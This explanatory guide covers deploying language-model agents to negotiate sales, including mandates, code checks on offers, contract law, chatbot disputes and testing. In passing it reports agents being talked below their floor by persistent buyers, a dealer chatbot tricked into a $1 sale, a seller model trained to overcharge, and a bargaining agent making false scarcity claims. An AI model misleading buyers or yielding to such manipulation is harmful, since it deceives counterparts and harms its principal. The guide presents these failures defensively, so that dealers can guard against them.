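If the school's buyer answers the €347 offer with "We accept", the dealer will probably have to supply 40 laptops on those terms, even if none of its staff have read the emails. Under the alternating-offers protocol, the designer decides which offers are possible, and acceptance is a separate move, but a language model negotiating by email can promise anything it can write. The dealer therefore has to limit what the agent may agree to, and both sides need to be able to tell when they have a deal.

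### What the agent may agree to

An agent's mandate is what its principal has authorised it to agree to. For the laptop sale, it could have four parts.

| Part of the mandate | What the dealer might set |
|---|---|
| Floor | At least €300 net per laptop |
| Permitted terms | Up to 40 laptops; delivery in four weeks, two weeks or one week; a warranty of one, two or three years |
| Spending cap | At most €2,000 for delivery and warranty on the whole order |
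| Approval needed | Any deal that nets less than €315 per laptop, and any request outside the permitted terms |

The floor alone would allow some deals the dealer might not want. At €392 with one-week delivery and a three-year warranty, the dealer would net €337 per laptop but take on €2,200 in delivery and warranty costs. A small firm may prefer to approve costs that large itself. A spending cap matters even more for an agent that buys. If the head authorised the school's own agent to spend €15,000, it could accept €347 per laptop (€13,880 in total) but not the opening price of €380 (€15,200).

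The agent needs the dealer's approval when it can't work out what a request would cost. If the buyer asks the dealer to collect the school's old laptops, the agent has no figure for the cost of collection. A discount for late delivery raises the same problem, because its cost depends on how often the dealer delivers late.

Asking for approval takes time, so the dealer shouldn't require it too often. On the concession schedule with β = 0.5, the agent's target is €320 in round 5 and €300 in round 6. With a threshold of €315, the agent can bargain alone for five days and consult the dealer before its last concession.

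### Checking every offer in code

The dealer could write the whole mandate into the language model's instructions, but models don't follow such instructions reliably. In earlier tests, some models sold below cost or revealed their minimum price without being tricked. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) also cites research in which people exploited language models in negotiations through persistence and adversarial messages.

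A dealer also can't assume that a model will walk away from a bad deal. For PieArena, Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and tested whether they reliably walked away when no deal could suit both sides, and whether they could complete a job negotiation without accepting less than their outside option. The final set had 13 models, but the researchers also dropped some for technical reasons, so these numbers don't show how many failed the tests.

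Ordinary code is much harder to talk round, because the buyer's arguments don't enter into its calculations. Suppose a persistent buyer has got the model to draft an offer of €320 with one-week delivery and a three-year warranty. To a model that compares the price with a €300 floor, this looks safe. Before the message goes out, the code works through these steps:

1. Read the offer from a structured command that the model has to fill in, with a value for every term.
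2. Compare the values with the permitted terms. One-week delivery and a three-year warranty are both allowed.
3. Subtract the costs: €320 − €20 − €35 = €265.
4. Compare the result with the floor. It is €35 too low, so block the offer.
5. Add up the delivery and warranty costs: 40 × €55 = €2,200. This is over the €2,000 cap, which is another reason to block the offer.

Without the check, the dealer would end up €1,400 worse off than if it had sold to the trade buyer.

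When the code blocks an offer, it should give the model a permitted one to send, such as €347 with two-week delivery and a one-year warranty. If the floor were the only limit and the model could keep raising the price until an offer passed, it might stop at €355, which nets exactly €300. The error message shouldn't state the shortfall, since that would reveal the floor to the model.

The same check has to run before the agent accepts a proposal. If the buyer proposes €320 on those terms, a one-word "Agreed" commits the dealer as much as an offer would. The code should also keep count of the laptops. If the agent offers the same 40 to three schools and all three accept, the dealer has sold 120. To prevent this, the dealer can reserve the laptops for one school until its offer expires, or state in every offer that the sale depends on stock.

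Code can still miscalculate if its figures are wrong. If the courier raises the price of one-week delivery by €10 and nobody updates the cost table, every offer with one-week delivery nets €10 less than the code calculates.

### What instructions changed in Project Deal

Principals also tell agents how to bargain, which is harder to put into code. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees in December 2025 for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Their answers became the agents' instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. AI agents negotiated both sides of every deal on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and nobody approved a deal before it closed.

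In the market where people actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals' fairness at around 4 on a seven-point scale, where each end meant the deal was unfair to one of the sides.

Telling an agent to be aggressive made little difference. Sellers who wanted aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic allowed for this, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. These sellers were also about 5 percentage points more likely to sell an item, but the margin of error is roughly 13 points either way, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others. Anthropic notes some tension between its result and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting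 strategies affected how their agents performed.

This is a reason for the laptop dealer to work harder on the figures in the mandate than on adjectives such as "tough". The evidence for the figures isn't conclusive, though, because people with better things to sell also tend to ask for more.

The choice of model had a clearer effect. In two of the four parallel markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. Across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the median item cost only $12. The participants didn't seem to notice, rating the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. A dealer can therefore judge an agent's bargaining more reliably by comparing its results with the floor and the targets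 than by general impression.

Short interviews also left gaps in what the agents knew about their owners. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard the owner already had, a mistake the owner would have caught if the agent had asked first. Anthropic states that the trial doesn't reflect how it thinks companies should deploy agents.

### Adviser or delegate

Asking first also has a drawback, because people may turn down or weaken good offers. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 243 people in the three-player chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of AI help based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested moves that the person could change, a coach commented on moves the person had drafted, and a delegate made moves that the person could not veto. People could play any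 turn without the help.

| Kind of help | People who would choose it again | Change in the group's share of the possible joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21 percent wanted no AI help. The last column compares these groups with groups in an earlier experiment that had no AI and achieved 54 percent of the possible gain.

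People preferred the adviser, although groups did better with the delegate. The evidence for the delegate's advantage is only suggestive. Chance would produce a gain at least that large about 3 times in 100, or about 10 times in 100 after correcting for the three kinds of help tested. The gains for individuals were smaller and less certain.

The researchers attribute this to people filtering out some of the value. When people asked the adviser for an offer, they changed it 29 percent of the time, more often to a smaller trade than to a larger one. Time pressure may also have contributed, because each turn lasted 60 seconds and the model took more than 10 of them, leaving people less time to consider the adviser's suggestions. A dealer who checks drafts between emails doesn't face that time limit.

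As a compromise, the researchers propose a veto window, in which the agent waits briefly before each move and goes ahead unless the person objects. The laptop dealer could have an hour to review each offer before it goes out. This suits routine offers within the mandate, but when a deal needs approval, the agent should treat no answer from the dealer as a no. In either case, the agent has to wait before sending the offer, because the buyer could accept it a minute later. The researchers warn that if people feel they have to audit every move, they lose much of the benefit of delegating.

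### When a counteroffer ends an earlier offer

Under the strict protocol in the experiment by Fu and colleagues, neither side could revive a rejected offer. Contract law has a similar rule, which an English court applied in *Hyde v Wrench* (1840). The owner of a farm offered to sell it for £1,000, and the buyer offered £950. After the owner refused, the buyer agreed to pay £1,000 and sued when the sale didn't go through. The judge, Lord Langdale, held that there was no contract, because the buyer had rejected the £1,000 offer by proposing £950 and could not revive it by accepting it afterwards. Some civil-law countries have much the same rule, including Germany, whose civil code treats an acceptance with changes as a rejection combined with a new offer.

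In the laptop sale, "350, and we need them sooner" therefore ended the agent's €365 offer. If the school later writes "Let's go back to the 365", it is making a new offer, which the dealer can refuse.

A question about terms doesn't end an offer the way a counteroffer does. In *Stevenson, Jacques & Co v McLean* (1880), a seller had offered iron at 40 shillings a ton, open until Monday. The buyers telegraphed to ask whether he would accept 40 for delivery over two months or, if not, how long he would give them. He sold the iron to someone else, and the buyers accepted his original offer before they learned of the sale. Mr Justice Lush held that their telegram was only an inquiry, so the offer had still been open. He contrasted it with a message that began "I offer forty", which would have been a counteroffer like the £950 in the earlier case.

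A few words can make the difference. "Could you do 350?" resembles the telegram, so the €365 offer might still be open. The agent might then offer the laptops to another school while the first could still accept them at €365. To avoid this, the agent can write "This replaces our offer of €365" and give each offer an expiry date. In some countries, including Germany, an offer normally binds the seller for a reasonable time unless the seller says otherwise, so there the agent should also state in each offer that the seller may withdraw or replace it.

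The rule also affects the agent's replies. The buyer's €350 offer, with two-week delivery and the two-year warranty carried over, falls short of the agent's target in round 4 but would meet it in round 5. By countering with €347 and a one-year warranty, the agent ended that offer, so it can't accept it the next day. It would have to propose those terms itself, and the school might no longer want them. If the agent had asked "Would a one-year warranty work for you at a lower price?", the €350 offer would probably have stayed open.

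### Legal rules for contracts made by software

People often accept an offer while changing part of it. Under Article 19 of the 1980 UN convention on international sales of goods, a reply that changes the offer is normally a counteroffer. But if the reply is meant as an acceptance and the changes are minor, it forms a contract that includes those changes, unless the other side objects without undue delay. Changes to the price, payment, quality, quantity, place or time of delivery, or extent of liability count as major.

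Suppose the school and the dealer are in different countries that have joined the convention. "Agreed at 347, with a two-year warranty" is almost certainly a counteroffer. "Agreed, and please label the boxes with the school's name" probably forms a contract, and the dealer has to label the boxes unless it promptly objects. An agent that reads only the "Agreed" would miss this duty.

Article 19 predates automated agents and doesn't deal with offers that no human has read. Under Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted since 1999, two software agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. A person can also form one with a software agent, for instance by doing something they are free to refuse and have reason to know will complete the transaction. Clicking a button marked "Accept this offer" fits that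 description better than sending an email that says "Sounds good".

UNCITRAL, the UN commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is a template for national laws and has no legal force itself. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take such actions, even if the result was unexpected.

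UNCITRAL's (2025) official guide to the law lists factors that help identify this person, including who deploys the system, who controls its settings and who benefits. In the laptop sale, all three point to the dealer. If a supplier's faulty software caused the problem, the dealer may have a claim against the supplier, separate from its contract with the school.

Countries can add an optional article on unexpected actions. Under it, one side can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side couldn't reasonably have expected that action and the first side knew or should have known this. If a misplaced decimal point led the agent to offer the laptops at €34.70 each, the school would surely realise something had gone wrong, and the dealer could get out of the deal. The dealer would probably have to honour the €320 offer with one-week delivery and a three-year warranty, because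 the school doesn't know the dealer's floor or costs and €320 is an ordinary price for these laptops.

| Legal text | Question it answers | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| UN sales convention, Article 19 | Does a yes with changes form a contract? | Most sales between businesses in different member countries |
| US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 14 | Can software form a contract without human review? | Nearly every US state |
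| UNCITRAL model law | Whose action is it when software makes an offer, and what if nobody expected it? | Countries that enact it |

Enactment may become more common. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth has drafted its own model law to make it easier to adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one.

### Disputes over what a chatbot offered

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a passenger travelling after a death in the family that they could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused the refund. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which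 handles small claims, rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given the passenger false information. It didn't rule that the chatbot had made a binding offer. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a company can owe money for a chatbot's statement even when the statement isn't part of a contract. For the laptop dealer, a false answer about warranty coverage could be as expensive as a bad price.

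The second case, from June 2026, did involve an offer. Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back a 2021 BMW X3. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" offered C$27,162.79 by text message, exactly the amount still owing on the car loan. Giacomelli countered with C$28,500. Quinn replied that the figure seemed reasonable, said the team would consider it and proposed an appointment that afternoon. Then a sales representative phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot, the offer was a mistake and the real figure was C$20,000. The dealership agreed to honour the first offer after the broadcaster CBC asked about it.

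Jalopnik assumes that Giacomelli could still accept the first offer after countering. Under *Hyde v Wrench*, a counteroffer ends the original offer, so he may not have been able to. If he wrote something like "I want 28,500", he probably ended the C$27,162.79 offer, whereas a question such as "Could you go to 28,500?" would have left it open. No court ruled on the case, so its outcome isn't evidence of what the law would have required. The dealership may simply have wanted to end the bad publicity.

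The dealership would have had a hard time arguing that Giacomelli must have spotted the mistake. It was odd that the offer matched his loan to the cent, but Jalopnik describes the price as quite reasonable. Jalopnik also mentions a user who tricked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. That user plainly knew the dealer hadn't intended that offer.

The dealership's sales manager told CBC that Quinn's job was only to relay offers made by staff, and that an employee's miscommunication had led it to treat the loan balance as the buy-back price. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) also reports that the chatbot confused the two amounts. Code could have enforced the rule by letting the chatbot quote a price only from a separate field for approved offers, but the loan balance would still have passed if an employee had typed it into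 that field. A second check against an estimate of the car's value might have caught the gap of more than C$7,000. The dealership instead decided that only its human employees would present buy-back offers.

### Closing the laptop sale

Suppose the buyer replies to the €347 offer, "The one-year deal works, and two weeks is fine." Both sides seem to agree on everything, but the agent had promised to send the full terms for confirmation, so the buyer may not regard this as the final yes. The agent should now close rather than keep looking for a better package, partly because the two sides can improve the deal later.

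Yang and Nyarko tested such improvements with 344 people who negotiated the sale of a web domain by chat and made binding offers separately. In half of the negotiations, after the two sides reached a deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each of them in confidence and proposed a new version, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both accepted 87 percent of the time. The new versions rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. People in these negotiations were also 0.74 points more satisfied with their final agreement on a seven-point scale, though the extra attention may explain some of that. The model was a neutral go-between, and a buyer would have less reason to confide in the dealer's own agent. But a suggestion made after the deal carries little risk for either side, because the original stands unless both agree to change it.

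To close the sale, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. Run the mandate check on the final package. It nets €337 per laptop, and delivery costs €400 in total, so it is within the floor and the spending cap. Reserve the 40 laptops. Both steps have to happen before the message goes out, because the dealer can't back out once the buyer accepts.
2. Restate every term, including those that the two sides settled early or never discussed, such as when the school has to pay.
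3. State the total. 40 × €347 = €13,880. A buyer who has misread the price or the number of laptops is more likely to notice it here.
4. Ask for explicit acceptance, and explain what it means and how long the offer lasts.
5. Record the reply and send the buyer a copy of the agreed terms.

The message could read:

> We're offering 40 refurbished laptops at €347 each, €13,880 in total. We'll deliver them to the school within two weeks of your acceptance, with a one-year warranty on each laptop. Payment is due 30 days after delivery. These are the full terms. If you're authorised to order for the school and agree to all of them, please reply "I accept". The order is then binding on both sides. This offer replaces our earlier ones and is open until 5 p.m. on Friday.

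The payment date is new, so the buyer may want to discuss it, and it would have been better to mention it in the opening email. The line about authority matters because the buyer has a mandate too. "Sounds good, I'll tell the head" may mean that the head has to approve the purchase, so the agent should ask about this before it records a sale.

If the dealer wants to approve every sale itself, the agent has to say so before the buyer accepts, for example by writing that the order becomes binding only when the dealer confirms it. Until then, the buyer isn't committed either and may keep looking elsewhere.

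The code should treat the reply as an acceptance only if it agrees to the whole package without changes. If the buyer writes "I accept, but could you deliver on a Tuesday?", the agent should answer the question about Tuesday first, because the buyer's yes may depend on it. PieArena avoided this ambiguity in its negotiations between people and AI agents by ending them with an explicit accept-or-reject step that listed the terms in a fixed format. A dealer can do much the same by emailing a link to a page that shows the terms and has an accept button.

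When the buyer accepts, the code marks all three terms as agreed in the deal record. It also stores the exact message that set out the terms, the buyer's reply, the time of each, and any approval the dealer gave. If the school later remembers a two-year warranty, the dealer can show which offer the buyer accepted.

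## Testing the agent with real people

An agent that handles the laptop sale well may still fail with the next buyer. Before relying on it to answer real enquiries, the dealer needs clear measures of success and tests that start with single sentences and end with live sales.

### What to measure

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Deal rate | Deals ÷ negotiations in which a deal was possible |
| Share of surplus | Agent's surplus ÷ (agent's surplus + person's surplus) |
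| Efficiency | Surplus created ÷ highest surplus possible |
| Deals below the floor | Deals worth less than the floor ÷ all deals |
| Valid final records | Deals whose stored terms match what both sides accepted ÷ all deals |
| Satisfaction | Average rating, for example from 1 to 7, from everyone who negotiated |

At €347 with two-week delivery and a one-year warranty, the dealer's surplus is €37 per laptop and the school's is €73:

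Dealer's share of surplus: €37 / (€37 + €73) = 33.6%

Efficiency: €110 / €110 = 100%

The dealer should also track its own surplus in euros, because its earlier, less efficient offer of €365 would have earned it €50 per laptop.

Both percentages depend on what the deal is worth to the school, which the dealer never learns in a real sale. They can be calculated only in tests where the organisers assign the buyer's values.

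Failed negotiations can also distort the results. Liang and Xu count a failure as zero when they calculate efficiency but leave it out of the buyer's share. When failures are left out, an agent could raise its average share by driving away all but the most generous buyers. Multiplying the deal rate by the average share per deal prevents this.

*TERMS-Bench* reports this product for 13 models that bargained over a single price with a simulated counterpart. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate, closing 99.9 percent of the possible deals, but it kept 52.3 percent of the surplus in them, for a score of 52.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3 percent and kept 69.9 percent of the surplus, for a score of 69.4 percent.

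A seller should measure the buyer's surplus too. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes a seller model whose training pushed its average price slightly above the most the buyer should have paid. In the laptop sale, that would be like charging the school more than €420 for two-week delivery and a one-year warranty. The buyers were language models, and people might be harder to fool. But a dealer who measured only its own gains from the deals would have considered the training a success. The training also cut the deal rate by 28 percentage points.

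Profit alone doesn't fully explain which negotiations people prefer. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, 180 people read pairs of sales conversations and chose the better one. A score that combined the buyer's profit, how far the price had fallen and whether the buyer got the product they wanted predicted these choices better than profit alone (0.80 against 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The researchers fitted the combined score to people's choices, which may explain part of its advantage.

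### Five stages of testing

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages | Errors in reading hard sentences | Errors that build up over a conversation |
| Replayed conversations | Errors in the deal record | How people would answer this agent |
| Simulated people | Deadlocks, floor breaches and other faults, over thousands of runs | The deal rate or satisfaction with real buyers |
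| Supervised trials | How people respond to the agent | Rare faults, or how the agent does without supervision |
| Live monitoring | Results in real sales | What buyers would have paid, or why they left |

In the first stage, the dealer collects difficult messages and writes the correct reading beside each one. The agent should read "365 is fine, but only with two-week delivery" as a single conditional offer, ask whether "35 each" is missing a zero, and not treat "Sounds good, I'll tell the head" as an acceptance. If the agent reads 95 percent of messages correctly and a sale takes five messages, it will misread at least one in about 23 percent of sales.

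Real messages are the best material for testing the agent. The accuracy of NegoChat's language software fell from 72 to 56 percent when new people used it. The marketplace benchmark by Wang and colleagues has 3,014 tasks covering 9,892 products, but a language model wrote the conversations, so a few hundred emails from the dealer's own customers could be a tougher test.

In the second stage, code feeds the agent an old email exchange one message at a time and compares the deal record with the correct one after each message. The dealer should choose exchanges in which someone reopened a settled term, withdrew an offer or went back to an earlier price. Replays can't test the agent's bargaining, because the buyer's later messages respond to what a salesperson wrote. If the salesperson offered €360 and the agent would have offered €347, the buyer's next message, "Could you do 355?", makes no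 sense as a reply to the agent.

Simulated buyers can respond to the agent's own offers. For some of them, no deal should be possible, such as a school that can get equivalent machines for €290. When Zhu and colleagues screened 232 models for PieArena, 149 walked away from a hopeless negotiation in all six runs, and only 20 of those 149 then passed the job-negotiation test all six times.

Six runs are too few for the dealer's purposes, because an agent that fails one time in ten has a 53 percent chance of passing all six. If 300 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 1 percent, at least with buyers like the simulated ones.

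Simulations also make it easy to compare designs. In TERMS-Bench, a fixed rule that moved 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer scored 38.7 percent. It beat GPT-4o-mini (18.9 percent) but scored well below the 12 stronger models (52 to 69 percent). The rule was cruder than the dealer's schedule, which takes the deadline into account, and price was the only term. Even so, the dealer should test its schedule against a strong model that sets its own prices within the mandate.

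Supervised trials can begin with paid volunteers who play the school's buyer. Each volunteer is assigned values and earns a bonus that depends on their surplus. The dealer can then move on to real enquiries, with a salesperson approving every message. It should assign enquiries to the agent or to a salesperson at random, because otherwise the agent may get all the easy ones. It should also count how often staff rewrite the agent's drafts, because frequent corrections will make the agent look better in the trial than it would on its own.

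These trials need more people than a small firm might expect. With 50 negotiations and a true deal rate of 60 percent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The 2013 comparison of menus and chat left its main question open partly because its groups were so small. In an early report on their competition, Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that they needed at least 100 negotiations with people per agent to rank the agents reliably. When they wrote the report, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, or about six for each of the 253 competitors' agents.

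Once the agent is live, the dealer can automatically track its deal rate, its surplus per laptop and the number of offers the mandate check blocks. Staff should also read a random sample of conversations, because automatic alerts catch only the faults someone anticipated. A satisfaction survey should include buyers who left without a deal, who are probably the least satisfied.

The dealer should repeat the earlier stages whenever the model changes, which can happen without notice. Five of the 13 models in PieArena had names that did not refer to a fixed version, so their providers could update them at any time.

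### How closely simulated people match real ones

Simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers.

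People sent short messages 29 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people. Simulated customers also tended to give every detail at the start and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. A simulated school might write, "We would like to offer €350 per laptop with two-week delivery and a two-year warranty." The agent then doesn't have to do the hardest part of its job, which is interpreting a message like "350, and we need them sooner."

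*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on similar shopping tasks. Simulations overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones, so the dealer can't correct the results by subtracting 14 points from each. Success rates also varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an agent tested only in simulation might serve those customers worse than the dealer realises.

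Zhou and colleagues found that a model's general ability didn't reliably predict how closely it resembled a human customer. When they rewrote one model's instructions to reflect how people behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Models are also poor substitutes for people's opinions. GPT-5.1 rated the agent more favourably than people did, especially on how human it seemed and on willingness to use it again. The benchmark's automatic check for success didn't match people's opinions either. People considered 71 percent of the conversations it marked as failed to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successful to be partly successful at best.

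These were customer-service tasks, where both sides want the problem solved. In bargaining, people and language models can also differ in how they concede. In the house sales studied for *LLM Rationalis?*, people made a few sharp concessions and otherwise held firm, scoring 0.64 to 0.72 on an index of rigidity. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller. An agent developed against buyers who concede a little in every message could mistake a real buyer's firmness for a final refusal.

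Similar totals can hide such differences, as they did for people and GPT-4o in the chip-trading game run by Qian and colleagues.

Simulated results can also change with the size of the deal. When Liang and Xu doubled the retail price in their supply negotiations from 60 to 120, the buyer's average share rose from 39.9 to 52.7 percent, mostly because the smaller models bargained differently. A dealer who tests the agent only on orders of 40 laptops can't assume the same results for orders of 5 or 400.

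Simulations can still reduce the number of human volunteers needed. Vaccaro and Curhan suggest running many negotiations between AI agents and using a smaller sample of people to correct the results. For example, suppose the agent reaches a deal in 75 percent of 1,000 simulated sales. People then play the buyer in 50 of those sales and reach a deal in 30 (60 percent), while the simulated buyers reached a deal in 36 of the same 50 (72 percent). Subtracting this 12-point gap from 75 percent gives an estimate of 63 percent for sales to people. This estimate is better than one from the 50 human sales alone only if people and simulated buyers tend to reach deals in the same sales.

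### Business students against GPT-5

Zhu and colleagues ran two studies in which students at an elite American business school negotiated with GPT-5. All of them had just taken a negotiation course.

| | Property sale | Job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Price only | Seven |
| Setting | In class | Take-home assignment |
| Student's role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate, at random |
| GPT-5 with extra scaffolding (private notes and plans) | About half of sessions | All sessions |
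| Completed sessions (deals) | 89 (82) | 55 (51) |
| Sessions analysed | 68 | 40 |
| GPT-5's share of surplus | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| Students' share (95% confidence interval) | 39.7% (35.5 to 44.2) | 53.8% (44.5 to 62.9) |

The researchers analysed only sessions that ended in a deal, and selected them so that the student and the model made the first move equally often.

GPT-5 clearly did better than the students on price, taking 58 percent of the surplus without scaffolding and 62 percent with it. The difference between those two figures is small enough to be chance. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so if this scenario favoured buyers, some of its lead came from the role, not skill. To test this, the researchers would have needed students on both sides, or GPT-5 as the seller.

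On the job offer, the students did slightly better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized difference, and Zhu and colleagues conclude only that there is no evidence of one that large. This doesn't prove the two sides were equal, because the confidence interval includes a clear advantage for the students.

The students in the job study may have done better because they had several terms to trade, because the setting was different, or because they had just been coached on deals with several terms.

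All the participants were students at one school, which limits how far the findings apply. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators, so the results may hold for professionals. A school's purchasing officer probably has less training, but has a real budget and can buy elsewhere, while the students were playing for course credit, feedback and a $200 prize draw.

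The format also left out much of what makes negotiating by email difficult. Negotiations lasted at most six rounds, each side had a formula for the value of every deal, and a formal confirmation step settled whether they had agreed. The studies therefore tested how well GPT-5 bargained, but hardly tested whether it could handle a vague acceptance or a buyer unsure what a warranty was worth.

Tests of models newer than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, have mostly used simulated opponents. *TERMS-Bench* covers Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but without human participants. The Osaka experiment used GPT-5.4 with 78 people, but the task was only to divide points under a strict protocol. There is little evidence on how the newest models bargain with people over several terms in ordinary language.

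### Agents already in use

Companies have started using negotiating agents without waiting for such evidence. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Walmart began using software from the company Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled individually. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) also names Maersk and Vodafone, and describes the resulting contracts as binding.

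These accounts show that the agents are in use, but not how well they negotiate. Measuring that would require a comparison, such as randomly assigning similar suppliers to the agent or to the existing process. For Walmart, the existing process may be no negotiation at all, so even a mediocre agent could be worth using. The laptop dealer's agent would replace a salesperson, so it would have to meet a higher standard.

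The online clothing retailer ASOS has used Nibble, a bot that haggles with shoppers over prices. To find out whether such a bot is worthwhile, the retailer would have to offer haggling to a random half of its visitors and compare profit per visitor between the two halves. Higher sales alone wouldn't show this, because the bot also gives discounts to people who would have paid the full price.

In *FishBargain*, Kong, Yan and colleagues (2025), who work for Alibaba, describe an agent for sellers on Xianyu, the company's second-hand marketplace. They write that thousands of sellers have tested it and that it helps them make more deals. For the published success rates, GPT-4o judged from the conversations whether the two sides had reached a deal and at what price. The rates don't measure completed sales, since a buyer who types "deal" may never pay.

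| Version | Success rate | Sale-to-list ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 55.3% | 4.8% |
| With a separate step that works out the buyer's price | 68.2% | 14.9% |
| Full system | 69.3% | 15.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the step that works out the buyer's price, including when the buyer states it indirectly, as in "How about a 20% discount?" The rest of the system, which plans the next move and chooses a persuasive style, added little. If this holds in real sales, it supports improving how the agent reads messages before working on persuasion.

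The sale-to-list ratio is the final price minus the seller's minimum, divided by the asking price minus that minimum. Kong and colleagues describe a higher ratio as better for the buyer, but the ratio rises with the final price, so a higher one is better for the seller. At 15.4 percent, the agent conceded most of the gap between its asking price and its minimum. In the laptop sale, where the opening offer netted €365 and the floor is €300, the same ratio would mean settling for about €310 net. The €347 deal nets €337, a ratio of 57 percent.

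*AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a trial registered by a researcher at Hunan University, may provide independent evidence from Xianyu. It randomly assigns 2,000 contacts with real sellers to four conditions to test whether AI helps buyers bargain. The registration gives 31 May 2026 as the end date but lists the trial as ongoing, with no results.

### Typical failures and their traces in the logs

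To find the cause of a failure, the dealer needs a log of the emails, the agent's reading of each message, the deal record before and after that message, the target for that round, the net value of each draft, any drafts the code blocked, and the model version.

| Failure | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|
| Misread message | The buyer corrects the agent ("No, I said two weeks") |
| Concession for nothing | The dealer's net falls although the buyer has offered nothing new |
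| Inconsistent offers | The price for the same terms falls and then rises again |
| Forgotten agreement | A settled term changes although nobody has reopened it |
| False claim | A statement about stock, costs or other buyers that isn't on the approved list |
| Failure to stop | The code blocks one draft after another and the talks continue |

Agents sometimes concede because of the other side's tone. In the tests for *TERMS-Bench*, the simulated counterpart's wording showed its attitude clearly in some negotiations and muted it in others. All 13 models kept less of the surplus when the attitude was clear, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. Warm messages led them to concede too much, and pressure made them erratic. The dealer can check for this by comparing the agent's concessions after friendly, neutral and angry messages that contain the same offer.

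Inconsistent offers are easy to find automatically. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* gives an example in which a GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, then returned to $480 and closed the deal. People rarely bargain like this. A selling agent that raised its price without changing the terms would similarly confuse a buyer and might seem to be acting in bad faith.

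Models also make errors when closing a deal. Four of the 13 models that Zhu and colleagues tested accepted terms worse than their outside option in 2 to 5 percent of their deals. GPT-4.1 calculated the value of its own deal correctly only 5 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2 always did. In negotiations over several terms, scaffolding made some weaker models' arithmetic worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80 to 57 percent, possibly because the private notes made its prompt longer.

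A negotiation can succeed even when its final record fails a check. Only 68 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's final records followed the required format, and the others often failed because the model had added an explanation to otherwise correct terms. The dealer should check whether the two sides had agreed before blaming the agent's bargaining.

False claims can also come from the agent's design. FishBargain picks a persuasive technique at random for each message, and one technique is to warn that the product may sell out soon. If the laptop agent did this while all 40 machines were still in stock, the log would contain a false claim that no buyer had noticed. Staff can find such claims by comparing the agent's messages with the dealer's stock records.

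Whenever staff find a message the agent misread, they should add it to the first stage of testing, along with the correct reading. The next version of the agent then has to read that message correctly before it deals with another buyer.
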